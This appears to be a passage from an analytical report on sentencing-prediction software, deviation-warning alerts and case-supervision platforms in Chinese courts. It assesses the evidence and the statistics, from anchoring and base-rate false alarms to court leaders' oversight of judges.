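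Xiao Baogong is a commercial-style sentencing predictor named after Judge Bao, an 11th-century official famous for his fairness. It compares the details of a case with past judgments and suggests a punishment. Prosecutors consult it before recommending a penalty and judges before imposing one, and both are free to reject its suggestion. It is very probably the same product as "Little Judge Bao", which the Oxford Institute lists separately, because that is what Xiao Baogong means in English. A district procuratorate in Guangdong province has used Little Judge Bao since 2022, and that tool also draws on official interpretations of the law. There is little public information on which courts use Xiao Baogong and for which crimes.

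### Faster cases and more agreement in Shanghai

In *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), Wu and Lin combined data from Shanghai's procuratorate with fieldwork to examine three settings in which prosecutors and judges used the 206 system. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

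The gap is 10.2 percentage points, so judges rejected recommendations about 30% less often when there was AI support. The summary doesn't give the number of cases or explain why only some had AI support. Without that explanation, the gap doesn't establish that the software improved the recommendations.

Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases. Suppose judges accepted 90% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, with or without AI. If about 65% of the AI group and 39% of the other group were simple cases, the acceptance rates would be roughly 76% and 66%, almost exactly what Wu and Lin report. That is a big difference between the groups, but it is plausible if prosecutors could choose when to use the system. Simple cases are also quicker, so this difference could account for at least some of the time saved. If the cases without AI were mostly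 older, changes in the law could have a similar effect.

Judges and prosecutors may also have agreed more because they saw the same number from the system. If the system doesn't account for a thief having returned the money, the prosecutor may recommend too long a sentence, and a judge who consults the same system may find the recommendation normal. The acceptance rate would then rise even though the sentence was wrong, so agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when the judge and prosecutor reach their views separately.

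A fairer test would randomly assign similar cases to prosecutors with and without the system, hide its output from the judges, and have experienced lawyers assess the sentences without knowing which group each came from. Until someone does this, the 75.8% shows that judges found recommendations made with AI more acceptable, but not why. The time saving is easier to believe, because it is clear how software that searches cases and reads files could save time, but 23% may overestimate its effect.

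### The number on the prosecutor's screen

Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives a reason to doubt that the system simply improves prosecutors' decisions. They found that prosecutors who saw its recommendation first struggled greatly to depart from it, even when the case called for a different sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring. The first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it, even when that number is a poor guide.

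Some of that influence may be sensible, since a junior prosecutor who has handled ten thefts has good reason to take an average of thousands seriously. Fieldwork can't easily separate this from undue deference, and the abstract of the full article is more cautious than the summary, with only the claim that AI "may" strengthen anchoring. But prosecutors do seem to give the number more authority than it deserves. As Bai's traffic cases show, a prediction very close to the average can hide a threefold range of sentences, and a prosecutor who sees only a single figure can't see that range.

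Suspects also hear the number through plea leniency, which China wrote into its criminal procedure law in 2018. A suspect who admits the crime and accepts the proposed punishment gets a lighter penalty or a quicker procedure, according to Xinhua's *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas* (2021). Wu and Lin put plea leniency's share of criminal cases at 87%. They describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the AI predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a plea.

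Whether three years is a good offer next to five depends on what the system has learned to predict. If the range is for defendants who do not plead guilty, three years may include a real discount. But if most of the past cases were plea cases and the developers did not separate them, the range already includes the usual discount, and the prosecutor is offering very little beyond that. The suspect can hardly find out which is true, because defence lawyers have no access to the system.

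Plea bargaining could also partly explain the Shanghai results. If an official-looking prediction persuades more suspects to plead guilty, their cases will move faster and judges will have fewer disputed recommendations to reject. The software would then affect both figures by changing how suspects behave rather than by making sentences more accurate.

### Is the judge an independent check?

Under the 2018 law, courts should "generally adopt" the prosecutor's recommendation in plea leniency cases. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court and four other national bodies, including the procuratorate, issued guidance that prosecutors in these cases should generally recommend an exact sentence instead of a range. Together, these rules appear to leave the judge with little to decide.

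Judges often follow prosecutors' sentencing recommendations, and the evidence suggests that this is less because the law tells them to than because a precise recommendation leaves them less room. Lin and Li tested both explanations in *Bindingness or Determinacy* (2026), using 32,916 judgments in drunk-driving cases. Lin is also one of the two scholars behind the Shanghai study.

Judges did not adopt noticeably more recommendations after 2018 because the rate was already extremely high, which suggests that the law was not the main cause. The form of the recommendation did make a difference. Lin and Li compared general recommendations, which give no figures, with ranges, and ranges with exact sentences. They matched cases with similar recorded features to avoid simply comparing easy cases with hard ones. Both comparisons showed a significant difference in how the recommendation affected the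 judge's sentence. Lin and Li suggest that an exact figure works as an anchor, and that prosecutors have gradually narrowed judges' choices by being more precise.

A less troubling explanation for part of this is that prosecutors, after years of working with local judges, may know what those judges will do and recommend exactly that. The judge would then be influencing the prosecutor. Lin and Li accept that the two sides have come to share a view of the right sentence, and think anchoring builds on that shared view. Matching can't fully settle the question, because prosecutors may give exact figures when they are most confident, and judgments don't record that confidence.

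Drunk driving is also an extreme case. The basic offence carries at most six months' detention, so judges and prosecutors have little to disagree about. In Shanghai, by contrast, judges rejected about a third of the recommendations made without AI. Since acceptance can vary this much between sets of cases, it is more plausible that a different mix of cases produced some of Wu and Lin's gap.

Lin and Li's result suggests how AI may affect sentencing, though they did not study it. Exact figures seem to influence judges most, and software makes it easy to produce one for every case. With the 206 system, the number can anchor the prosecutor first, then the suspect during plea talks, and finally the judge, who may look at the same prediction and take it as confirmation.

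The criminal procedure law lets judges reject a recommendation that is clearly inappropriate. The procuratorate's 2021 rules require evidence for each circumstance that affects the proposed sentence, so a judge can check, for example, whether a thief really returned the money. Zhou Guangquan (2020) argues in *量刑的实践及其未来走向* that a judge may also change a recommendation when the defence lawyer objects with good reason, even if the defendant has agreed to it. Zhou considers a sentence accurate if it fits the offender's culpability, regardless of how often courts adopt recommendations.

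These powers work best against mistakes about the facts of a case. They do much less to correct a mistake in the software's weights, such as giving too little credit for surrender, because that mistake affects every similar case and soon looks like normal practice. The judge is therefore an effective check on the prosecutor but a weak one on the software they share. Courts and prosecutors' offices also built the 206 system together and have to keep working together, which does little to encourage judges to question its numbers.

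Wu and Lin propose that judges form their own opinion before they consult the AI. This would take few resources, and it would work even better if judges also had to write down the sentence they first arrived at. But in a plea case the prosecutor's recommendation is already in the file, so the court would have to withhold that too until the judge had settled on a sentence.

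## Warnings when a judgment departs from the usual outcome

A sentencing aid shows its prediction to prosecutors and judges before they decide. A deviation warning system compares the same kind of prediction with the sentence in a draft or finished judgment and sends an alert if the two are too far apart. A judge who never looked at the prediction may still have to explain why the sentence differs from it.

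### From a prediction to an alert

The program first estimates the usual outcome, either from similar past cases or with a model trained on them. It then subtracts this estimate from the sentence in the draft. The gap in months isn't enough on its own, because three extra months are unremarkable for a crime whose sentences vary by years but striking for one on which judges nearly always agree. The program therefore divides the gap by the spread of sentences in similar cases. A common measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average:

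deviation score = (draft sentence − average of similar cases) / standard deviation of similar cases

If the score passes a threshold in either direction, the program sends an alert.

Take the thief from the earlier example, who stole 8,000 yuan, pleaded guilty, returned the money and should get 8.4 months. Suppose the judge forgets the 40% reduction and drafts a sentence of 13.2 months. If similar thieves got 8.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months, the score is

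(13.2 − 8.4) / 2 = 2.4

With a threshold of 2, the judge's mistake triggers an alert. If the standard deviation were 4 months, the score would be only 1.2 and the mistake would not trigger one.

The choice of comparison cases matters as much as the threshold. Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律*, found that legal factors, such as the seriousness of the crimes, explain most of the difference in sentences between regions. But they found that judges in richer regions treat the same sum of money as less harmful. A program that compared a theft in Shanghai with thefts across the country could therefore flag a sentence that is normal for Shanghai. Using only local cases would avoid this, but if all the local judges were too harsh, the program would treat their harshness as normal.

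### Which judges stand out in Beijing

Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, applied this kind of score to judges instead of single judgments. The study used 47,655 cases of theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and serious traffic accidents, with each defendant counted as a separate case. Beijing's basic courts decided them between 2014 and 2020, under 340 presiding judges. Wu Yuhao kept to one city and one level of court so that the judges would work under the same local rules.

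The first step was to split the variation in sentences into differences between judges and differences among the cases of the same judge. The share that depends on the judge is

variance between judges / (variance between judges + variance within each judge's cases)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the published variances also give the spread between judges in months.

| Offence | Share of variation linked to the judge | Spread between judges | Judges more than 1 standard deviation out | Judges more than 2 out |
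|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 7.8% | 4.3 months | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6.1% | 11.2 months | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 11.3% | 4.8 months | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 7.0% | 10.3 months | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Traffic accidents | 5.3% | 2.8 months | 23.1% | 6.9% |

The judge's identity thus explains between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences. This is not a percentage of sentence length, and a small share of the variation can still mean a large difference between judges. Wu Yuhao confuses the two measures in one illustration, which turns a 10% judge effect into about four months on a three-year sentence. Calculating from the variances happens to give a similar figure for intentional injury, but for fraud the typical difference between judges is nearly a year.

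Some of the apparent judge effect may come from differences between the cases. The published steps for this first calculation include no adjustment for the facts, so a judge who happened to get more serious cases could add to the effect.

The second step did control for the facts of each case, such as surrender, repeat offending and compensation, and measured how far each judge's sentences were from the collective average. About three quarters of the judges were within one standard deviation of that average. For every offence, more of the outliers were harsh than lenient.

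In a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of values are more than two standard deviations from the average, whether the judges differ by days or by years. A threshold set there will always flag some judges, so the last column of the table isn't a count of bad judges.

Wu Yuhao is most concerned about judges who stand out on several offences, since they may have a mistaken general approach to punishment. Of the 340 judges, 73 deviated by more than one standard deviation on at least two offences, which is only slightly more than would be expected if a judge's scores on different offences were unrelated. The average judge heard cases on between three and four of the five offences, and about a quarter of judges deviated this much on each, so roughly a fifth would do so on two or more by chance. The five judges who deviated this much on at least four offences are somewhat harder to attribute to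 chance.

The small number of robbery cases per judge adds to the problem. The average judge in the robbery sample had only 11 cases, and sentences from the same judge had a standard deviation of about 37 months. Chance alone could move an average of 11 such sentences by around 11 months, which is as much as the spread between judges. Controlling for the facts reduces this noise but probably doesn't remove it. The theft figures are more reliable because there are about 85 cases per judge.

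Wu Yuhao cautions courts against treating a high score as proof of a mistake, because the presiding judge may have followed the other members of the panel, the adjudication committee or a superior. Wu proposes that supervisors interview the judge to look for the cause, that judges know about the monitoring and can object to it, that the data and method be open to checking, and that no decision be based on the score alone. Wu also describes a program that takes in a region's criminal judgments and lists judges who may need correction. A court could easily adopt that program without the safeguards.

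### A neural network that looks for outliers

A second study, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, looked for unusual judgments rather than unusual judges. It used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges, to train neural networks to predict the sentence imposed from the text. It used a long short-term memory model, a type of network that reads a text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. The error for each case is the difference between the predicted sentence and the actual one.

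They then ranked the charges by a heterogeneity index:

index = median size of the error for a charge / median sentence for that charge

If the model's predictions were typically off by 3 months for a charge with a median sentence of 12 months, the index would be 0.25. The three charges with the highest scores were producing or selling obscene materials for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds. The researchers concluded that sentences for these charges were the most likely to be too light or too heavy.

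But a high index shows only that the model predicts outcomes for a charge badly. Judges may be inconsistent, or they may be responding sensibly to facts that the model can't use. These explanations are hard to separate in misappropriation cases. A further analysis found that confession shortened sentences and larger sums lengthened them, as expected under the law, but the effect of using the money for business looked abnormal. The researchers thought this might point to a source of unfair sentences, though it might also reflect something peculiar to the crime.

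This model may also miss unusual sentencing in draft judgments. Its input includes both the facts the court found and the section giving the court's view, which judges write to support the sentence. A judge who drafts a harsh sentence will probably describe the crime in harsh terms, and the model may then predict a harsh sentence that matches the draft.

Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases to judge whether the model was right to flag them. This check is useful because it compares the software with legal reasoning, not just with more past sentences. But the researchers chose the two cases as representative examples, and two cases are too few to show how often the flags are right. To measure that, experts would need to review a random sample of perhaps several hundred cases without knowing which ones the model had flagged.

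### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because most judgments are not out of line. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 judgments, 20 are out of line. A system that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

| | Truly out of line | In line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
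| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are right. At these rates, a judge in Shenzhen, who handles about 600 cases a year, would get around 68 alerts, and about ten of them would point to a real problem.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alerts correct but misses more bad judgments. If the system wrongly flagged only 2% of ordinary judgments and caught 60% of the bad ones, it would produce about 32 alerts, of which 12 would be right. The share of correct alerts would rise to about 38%, but the number of bad judgments missed would double from 4 to 8. Which threshold is better depends on how much work an alert creates and how much harm a missed error does. Fairly frequent errors are acceptable in a note on the judge's screen, but an alert that starts an inquiry into the judge should be wrong much less often.

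Alerts based on a fixed rule can be much more accurate than alerts about unusual sentences. Whether a judgment cites the correct article of the law usually has a definite answer, so a program that reads the document correctly can be right nearly every time. It is harder to tell whether 13.2 months is too long for a theft, because that depends on facts about the case that the program doesn't have. Reporting one accuracy figure for both kinds of alert would make the sentencing alerts look more accurate than they are.

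### Who gets the alert

In 2015 the Supreme People's Court told court presidents and division chiefs to start supervision when a judgment conflicted with a similar one from the same court or the court above. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* reported in January 2019 that some courts were testing an "abnormal judgment warning" that automated this, mainly for criminal sentences. If a judgment differed greatly from those in similar cases, the system alerted the judge's superiors and prompted them to start supervision. Judges who used such systems also complained that the similar cases they were shown weren't similar enough. If the warnings relied on equally poor matches, many of them must have been wrong.

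Later accounts describe a similar arrangement. Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* (2024) reports that courts have built models from similar cases, and that a major departure in the judge's document triggers an automatic warning so that court leaders can use their supervisory powers. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and documents, reports that the alert comes while the judgment is still a draft, that some platforms propose a "correction", and that judges must justify a departure to court leaders before they can proceed. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

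Luo gives no figure for how many courts work like this. It matters whether the alert comes before or after judgment, because a leader who sees the draft can still influence the result. If the judge can't proceed without satisfying that leader, the warning brings back part of the old case-approval system for the cases it flags.

Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, has one of the better-known warning platforms, but there is little public evidence of how it works in practice. Official figures on how many alerts it has issued, and how many of them judges have accepted or rejected, do not appear to be public. Luo quotes judges from a Jiangsu court, but they were talking about software that drafts judgments, not the warnings.

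Shanghai's "digital court" is much better documented. *论数字法院* (2024), which Jia Yu wrote as president of the Shanghai High People's Court, describes how the court makes an alert. A judge notices a recurring mistake and proposes a rule for finding it. The court turns the rule into a model, runs it on finished cases across the city and has people check the results. If the model is accurate enough, the court builds it into the case-handling system, where it runs automatically when a case reaches a certain stage. The model can therefore find errors in old judgments and prevent them in new ones. Jia Yu writes that checking and responding to alerts has become part of judges' daily work.

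The specification for the next version, *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, requires the contractor to finish by the end of 2026. Possible trigger points include filing, assignment to a judge, scheduling of the hearing, the final draft and closure. The people mainly responsible for the case, usually the judge in charge and the judge's assistant, get a pop-up, while other panel members and the clerk see only a static notice. The system forces alerts about serious risks onto the screen and delivers minor ones silently, but it can force a minor alert onto the screen if judges have left that type unanswered for a long time.

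Most of the models in the specification check procedure, fees or wording. Of the relatively few that concern the outcome, one looks for judgments that overlook a defendant's status as a repeat offender. Another group checks whether fines are consistent in cases such as theft, bribery and financial fraud, and is probably the closest to a deviation warning. Shanghai's system is therefore mainly a tool for correcting errors, so evidence that judges find it useful wouldn't show that they find sentencing alerts useful.

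The judge's duty also seems lighter than in Luo's account. The judge marks an alert as helpful or unhelpful, and can add that it served as a reminder, that the matter needs discussion or that they have checked and changed the document. The specification does not require the judge to get a leader's agreement before ignoring an alert. But the system will list the types of alert that have had no response for a week, a month or three months, and report how promptly each court responds, so a court that routinely ignores alerts will be visible in the figures.

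### What Shanghai counts

By June 2024, according to Jia Yu, Shanghai's courts had proposed over 6,000 uses for the system, built 1,390 models, rolled out more than 590 and embedded more than 320 in the case-handling system. Fewer than a quarter of the models could therefore warn a judge during a case. This may mean the court's checks are strict, though some models were probably just waiting to be embedded.

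These figures count models, not alerts. One model found 923 suspected false lawsuits, which is the closest thing to a result. In these cases, people appeared to have forged car sales to get money from the auction of valuable Shanghai number plates. Jia Yu writes that the courts dealt with the cases according to law, but doesn't say how many turned out to be false. The model also searches for a particular fraud, so its success is weak evidence about software that compares sentences.

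Shanghai plans to collect most of the missing figures. Its new system will report how many alerts each model sends, how many responses it gets and how many of those are positive. It will also list separately the complaints from courts other than the one that built the model, presumably because a court may judge its own model more leniently. These reports are for internal use, and Shanghai also appears to have no public totals of alerts issued, accepted and rejected.

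If the court publishes its "helpful rate", the figure would leave out alerts that nobody answered, because the specification divides helpful responses by all responses. In a hypothetical case where judges answered 200 of 1,000 alerts and called 160 helpful, the rate would be 80%, even though judges had called only 16% of all alerts helpful. The number of times judges changed the document would be more informative, as long as someone also checked that the changes were improvements.

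### What the warnings are good for

The best argument for warnings is that they can catch careless errors while they are still easy to fix. Jia Yu explains that even a small slip in a finished judgment needs a formal correction, and that a mistake in the operative part may need a retrial. In one kind of error that Shanghai's models look for, a criminal court orders a defendant to repay a victim and a civil court awards the same money again. Each judge might be unaware of the other case. A program with access to both cases has an advantage here, and the judge loses little by checking.

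Corruption is harder to detect because a judge who takes a bribe to cut a sentence slightly will stay within the normal range and never trigger an alert. Patterns across many cases are more revealing. Shanghai found that the clients of some lawyers or other representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal. The system now alerts court leaders when one of these representatives appears in a case, and the leaders must review it within a set time. An honest lawyer who mostly takes minor cases could have a similar record, so the comparison has to account for the type of client. Jia Yu doesn't say how many of these reviews found wrongdoing.

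The main objection to these warnings is that they turn past practice into a rule. Wu Yuhao gives the example of repeat offenders, for whom the guidelines allow an increase of 10% to 40%. If most judges add about 10%, a judge who adds 40% will stand out despite following the guidelines. Wu thinks it would be right to correct that judge, because judges' collective habits reflect changes in society that the guidelines can't keep up with. That is reasonable if the judges adjusted for good reasons. But they may also have copied one another or followed the same software, and then the warning enforces a narrower range than the guidelines set.

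Zhou Shaohua (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, argues that no two cases are entirely the same, and that a formal demand for equal results treats justified differences as injustice. Zhou would accept a different sentence if it remains proportionate and does more justice to the individual case. A deviation score measures how far a sentence is from the others, so it can't distinguish a thoughtful exception from a mistake that is equally far away. Shi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice*, lists the inability to make value judgements among the problems of AI sentencing, along with selective data and the misreading of past decisions.

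Departing from the usual sentence also makes more work for judges, who may have to answer an alert, write an explanation and persuade a superior before moving on to the next case. Fan Chuanming argues that, since courts also appraise judges on measurable results, a self-interested judge will use less discretion and satisfy the formal standard. This argument is based on incentives rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible, especially for judges with hundreds of cases a year.

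If judges respond this way, the scoring method will increase the pressure over time. In the theft example, a sentence of 11.4 months is 3 months above the average and scores 1.5, which is below the threshold. Suppose judges avoid alerts by moving towards the average, and the standard deviation falls from 2 months to 1.2. The same sentence now scores 2.5 and triggers an alert, although neither the law nor the crime has changed. A court could prevent this by fixing the threshold in months, or by recalculating the standard deviation without the judgments that judges changed after an alert.

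Warnings also check for only one kind of mistake. A judge who gives the usual sentence to someone who deserved an exception will not get an alert. To find such cases, courts would need experienced judges to review a random sample of the judgments that the software did not flag.

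## Platforms that let court leaders monitor cases

Deviation warnings concern the outcome a judge has chosen, but other court software starts working as soon as a case arrives. It identifies sensitive cases, prompts court leaders to monitor them, and logs what the judge and the leader each do. The legal basis for this monitoring is "trial supervision and management", court leaders' formal power and duty to monitor certain cases that other judges handle.

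This duty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2015 reform, which ended leaders' power to approve judgments in cases they had not heard. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) reviews fieldwork and courts' own research on what followed. Leaders feared that supervising a case would count as illegal interference, so some held back, and then worried that they were losing control of the most important cases.

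### Which cases count as sensitive

The 2015 document listed the cases that leaders must supervise, known as the Four Types of Cases, but barely defined them. Local courts wrote their own definitions, and in November 2021 the SPC issued a national guiding opinion, which Finder and Papagianneas summarise in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases & Its Implications* (2022). The categories are now:

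1. major, difficult, complex or sensitive cases;
2. cases that involve a large group or cause widespread public concern, and might affect social stability;
3. cases whose outcome might conflict with decisions of the same court or a higher one in similar cases;
4. cases in which someone has reported the judge for breaking the law.

Whether a case belongs to the second category depends on more than the number of people involved. The drafters would normally leave out a traffic accident with many victims because it carries little risk of unrest. They may include a dispute over compensation for seized land because the result could prompt others to sue, or a single murder case because of public anger. Deviation warnings help to detect cases in the third category, which now covers similar cases from the past three years.

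The first category is so broad that, as Finder and Papagianneas point out, it could in theory cover a case in any area of law. A separate article lets leaders use the same powers outside the Four Types, for example when the sum in dispute is very large or the court plans to impose a death sentence or acquit a defendant. A plan to convict is not on that list, so judges may face more scrutiny when they want to acquit than when they want to convict. The SPC kept the wording loose so that courts could adapt it to local conditions. This will do little to stop courts from applying the Four Types too broadly, which the SPC had complained some were doing.

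### What leaders may do and must record

Under the 2021 opinion, a leader may ask for a progress report, read the file, attend the hearing or ask the judges to reconsider their decision. The leader may also send the case to the professional judges' meeting, the adjudication committee or the next higher court. A panel must hear the case, and leaders may change its members or have a leader preside. Acting within these powers does not count as interference.

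Leaders may not change the panel's decision themselves. But Fan Chuanming notes in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2024) that a leader who dislikes a draft can send the case to the adjudication committee, whose decision binds the panel. Papagianneas adds that the policy opinion does not expressly ban oral instructions, which used to be the main way leaders influenced cases.

The opinion requires leaders to record their supervision in the case file and on the court's case-handling platform. Lawyers cannot see these records. Judges can be liable for hiding that a case belongs to the Four Types or for refusing supervision. Leaders can be liable if they fail to supervise properly, either deliberately or through gross negligence, and serious consequences follow. Supervision also counts towards a leader's performance evaluation. The opinion directs courts to use their software to identify the cases, remind judges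 to report them and prompt leaders to act.

### Yibin's checklist

Some courts had built such software before the SPC asked for it nationally. Papagianneas examines two examples, one from a provincial high court and one from the intermediate court of Yibin, a city in the south-western province of Sichuan. The Yibin court wrote detailed rules in 2017 and 2018 and then built a platform to enforce them. Its rules were stricter than the later national ones in that they banned oral instructions, which the court called a hidden form of the old case-approval system.

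Automatic detection was useful partly because judges had a reason not to report certain cases. Fan cites research showing that some judges did not report Four Types cases because supervision would slow the cases down and hurt the judges' case-closure figures.

The Yibin court turned the Four Types into lists of specific items for criminal, civil and administrative cases. A decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next, sorts incoming cases. If 60 workers sued a factory for unpaid wages, for example, the program might check whether the case is civil, whether it is a labour dispute, and whether the number of claimants is above a limit. It would flag the case if all three were true. Other branches would flag gang crime cases, or cases in which a party is a government department of the same rank as the court.

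The flag goes to a court leader, who must review the case and either choose a measure from a fixed list or decline to supervise. The platform records why it flagged the case, what the leader decided and why, and how the supervision ended. It also records when a leader does not respond, so a leader who is afraid of leaving a record can no longer avoid one by staying out of the case. This probably encourages leaders to pick a mild measure, such as asking for a progress report, whether or not the case needs it.

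Judges can also request supervision with one click. Because a judge might do this to share the blame for a hard decision, a leader can end the process if the case does not belong to the Four Types. For the most sensitive cases, the platform alerts the court one level up, which can supervise the case itself or leave it to the local court. Each court sets in advance how sensitive a case must be to trigger this alert.

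The platform also tracks every procedural step. If a judge misses a deadline, it can freeze the case until the judge reports to a leader and the leader unfreezes it. This is a sensible way to enforce time limits, but it also gives leaders a reason to discuss even cases that are not sensitive, at a time when the judge needs them to unfreeze the case.

### Jiangxi's province-wide platform

The high court of Jiangxi, a province in south-eastern China, had relied largely on the discretion of the staff who registered new cases to pick out the sensitive ones, and leaders found out about some of these too late. Its "Trial e-Management Platform" now screens the electronic file of every new case, compares it with other cases and produces a risk assessment. It sends Four Types cases straight to a leader, who has to choose a measure on the platform. The court describes this as AI. Papagianneas gives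 no detail on how the platform measures risk, so it is harder to assess than Yibin's lists.

The platform also collects overdue cases from the whole province and looks for the cause of the delay. It monitors 41 "integrity risk" points in the judicial process and sends a warning when it detects a procedural error at one of them. If the warnings cover only procedural errors, they would be a weak defence against corruption, because a judge who takes a bribe can still follow every step correctly.

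The most unusual function deals with appeals. When a higher court overturns a judgment or sends it back for retrial, the platform notifies the judge who wrote it and prompts them to reply. If that judge objects, the appeal judge can respond with a justification. If the two judges still disagree, the high court's case review committee examines the case, and the platform permanently stores the committee's opinions.

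This could help lower-court judges, because reversals count against their court in performance evaluations and the platform gives them a way to contest one. But in its own report, the court admits that first-instance judges were reluctant to object, that appeal judges disliked it when they did, and that some local courts hardly used the platform. These admissions are believable, since the report was meant to present the project as a model. A formal right to disagree does little to help judges if they expect to suffer for using it.

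### A log that constrains both sides

Both platforms record the judge's actions and the leader's supervision in the same system. Papagianneas describes the Yibin platform as one that "watches the watchdogs". A leader can see that a judge missed a deadline, and a higher court can see that the leader asked the panel to reconsider its decision.

There is good evidence that courts had a problem with unrecorded interventions. In fieldwork that Papagianneas cites, court leaders avoided registering their interventions, including lawful ones. They had enough influence over judges' careers to persuade them not to make a record. Judges also had their own reasons to agree, because a recorded intervention could trigger a formal investigation that endangered everyone involved. This is compatible with the finding that the duty to record made leaders more hesitant, since the duty may have prevented many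 interventions and led leaders to hide some of the others.

The platforms close part of this gap by recording leaders' measures automatically, so a judge no longer has to report a superior. But they record only what happens on the platform. In the case of the 60 workers, a leader could select "request a progress report" and then tell the judge in the corridor how the case should end. The log would show only the request, and the supervision would look proper. Finder and Papagianneas wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether judges and leaders had developed informal ways around the system.

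It is also unclear how well the platforms work when people do use them properly. Papagianneas relied on the courts' own "model case" accounts, along with official rules and earlier research. He stresses that these sources show what the designers wanted, but not whether the platforms changed how leaders supervise or how judges decide. Answering that would require at least the number of cases flagged, the share in which a leader acted, and how often the panel then changed its decision, none of which the study includes.

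### Judges who are always visible

Even a leader who never intervenes may influence a judge through the platform. This is the central argument of Fan's *被敞视的法官*, a paper about how digital courts affect judges' power. Leaders used to see a case mainly through documents, such as a judge's report or a draft judgment, and only at certain stages. Now they use the same platform as the judge and can look in at any time, and the judge cannot tell whether they are looking.

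Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see the guard. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design to explain how people start to police themselves when someone might be watching. Chinese courts call a similar approach "silent management". The software stays in the background unless a judge breaks a rule or seems likely to.

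The system in Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang province, has 60 risk indicators and gives red, yellow and blue warnings. Some courts go further, and Fan's paper on trial management mentions one that records audio and video of panels' deliberations, which are supposed to be secret. A junior member of a panel who disagrees with a court leader's known view may well be less frank on camera.

Constant monitoring adds to the pressure that performance evaluations already put on judges to meet formal standards. Fan worries that judges will stop doing the work no standard covers: interpreting a rule's purpose and sometimes departing from earlier decisions. An evaluation based on consistency would score two courts equally well whether they reached the same result because the same principle applied to both cases or because neither judge wanted to explain a difference.

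Fan does not measure this effect. The comparison with the panopticon is also imperfect, because Yibin's leaders are watched too. A higher court can check what they did and when they failed to respond. But this does not help the judge much, because the judge still can't see who is watching, and the record of what leaders do goes to their superiors instead of the judges below them.

### The return of sign-off

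In 2023 the SPC began to promote *yuehe*, or review and sign-off. A court leader reads the judges' draft judgment and must approve it before the court can print it. The leader checks the procedure, the reasoning, the consistency with other cases and whether the order can be enforced in practice. The leader also checks whether the judgment will have good legal, political and social effects.

Fan considers this a partial return to the sign-off that the earlier reform abolished. The SPC insists that review differs from the old sign-off. A comparison of the three arrangements shows where the two differ.

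| | Case approval, before the 2015 reform | Supervision of the Four Types | Review and sign-off, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Any case | The Four Types and some others | The Four Types, other set categories and a random sample |
| A leader who disagrees | Could in effect decide the outcome | Can ask the judges to reconsider or send the case to a meeting or committee | Can ask the judges to reconsider or send the case to a meeting or committee |
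| Can the court issue the judgment without a leader's approval? | No | Yes, unless a leader has sent the case elsewhere | No |

Review and sign-off therefore restores the most powerful feature of case approval, the ability to hold back a judgment, for a large group of cases, though not all. A leader who wants a different result still has to go through the judges or a committee. This requirement is a safeguard against a leader who wants to do a friend a quiet favour, but it is much weaker when the court's leaders agree among themselves, because they also sit on the adjudication committee.

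The platforms strengthen court leaders' oversight. Under case approval, leaders had to rely on judges to tell them what was important in a file. Now a leader can follow a flagged case from the day it arrives and, if it falls under review, refuse to release the judgment.

The wide scope of review creates a lot of work for court leaders. In one city court that Fan studied, division chiefs review at least 10% of the cases in the pool for random checks, as well as any that judges bring to them. Deputy presidents take the Four Types and other difficult cases, and the president takes those with a major impact on the city or the country. If a division had ten judges who each finished 300 cases in the random pool a year, its chief would have to read at least 300 judgments from the sample alone, more than one per working day. The chief would probably skim most of them. Fan doubts that courts can make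 review effective without using too many resources.

The official justification is that the earlier reform went too far, leaving judges with too little restraint and leaders "unwilling, afraid and unable" to manage, so the quality of judgments suffered. But several of the court managers Fan interviewed in 2023 and 2024 disagreed. One said that both quality and efficiency had improved after judges gained more power. Their view carries some weight because the new practice gives managers like them more authority, though a handful of interviews cannot show what happened across the country.

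Another manager was more candid, saying that young judges know the law well but do not know how to look at a case politically or handle its social effects, and that review is there to teach them. If that is the main purpose, better legal training would not make review unnecessary.

Fan sees the change as the latest phase of a cycle. Courts gave judges more independence in the 1980s and 1990s, then introduced trial management in 1999. They tightened it around 2010, after another round of delegation, and again in 2023. In *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (2024), Fan describes review and sign-off as an extension of the existing logic of supervision, in which each judge's decision is part of a network that also carries policy, performance targets and personnel decisions. On this view, the software made the latest tightening easier and more thorough but did not cause it.

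Fan would keep supervision but limit when it is compulsory. A judge who plans to acquit someone may come under pressure from the police or the procuratorate, and a court can resist that pressure better than one judge can, so Fan would let judges ask for review in such cases. On disputed questions of law, leaders and committees would only give advice. Compulsory review would mostly apply to cases where the court has to weigh matters outside the law, such as diplomacy or social stability. This would protect legal reasoning in most cases, but political considerations may still come first in the rest.

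### A side effect or the aim?

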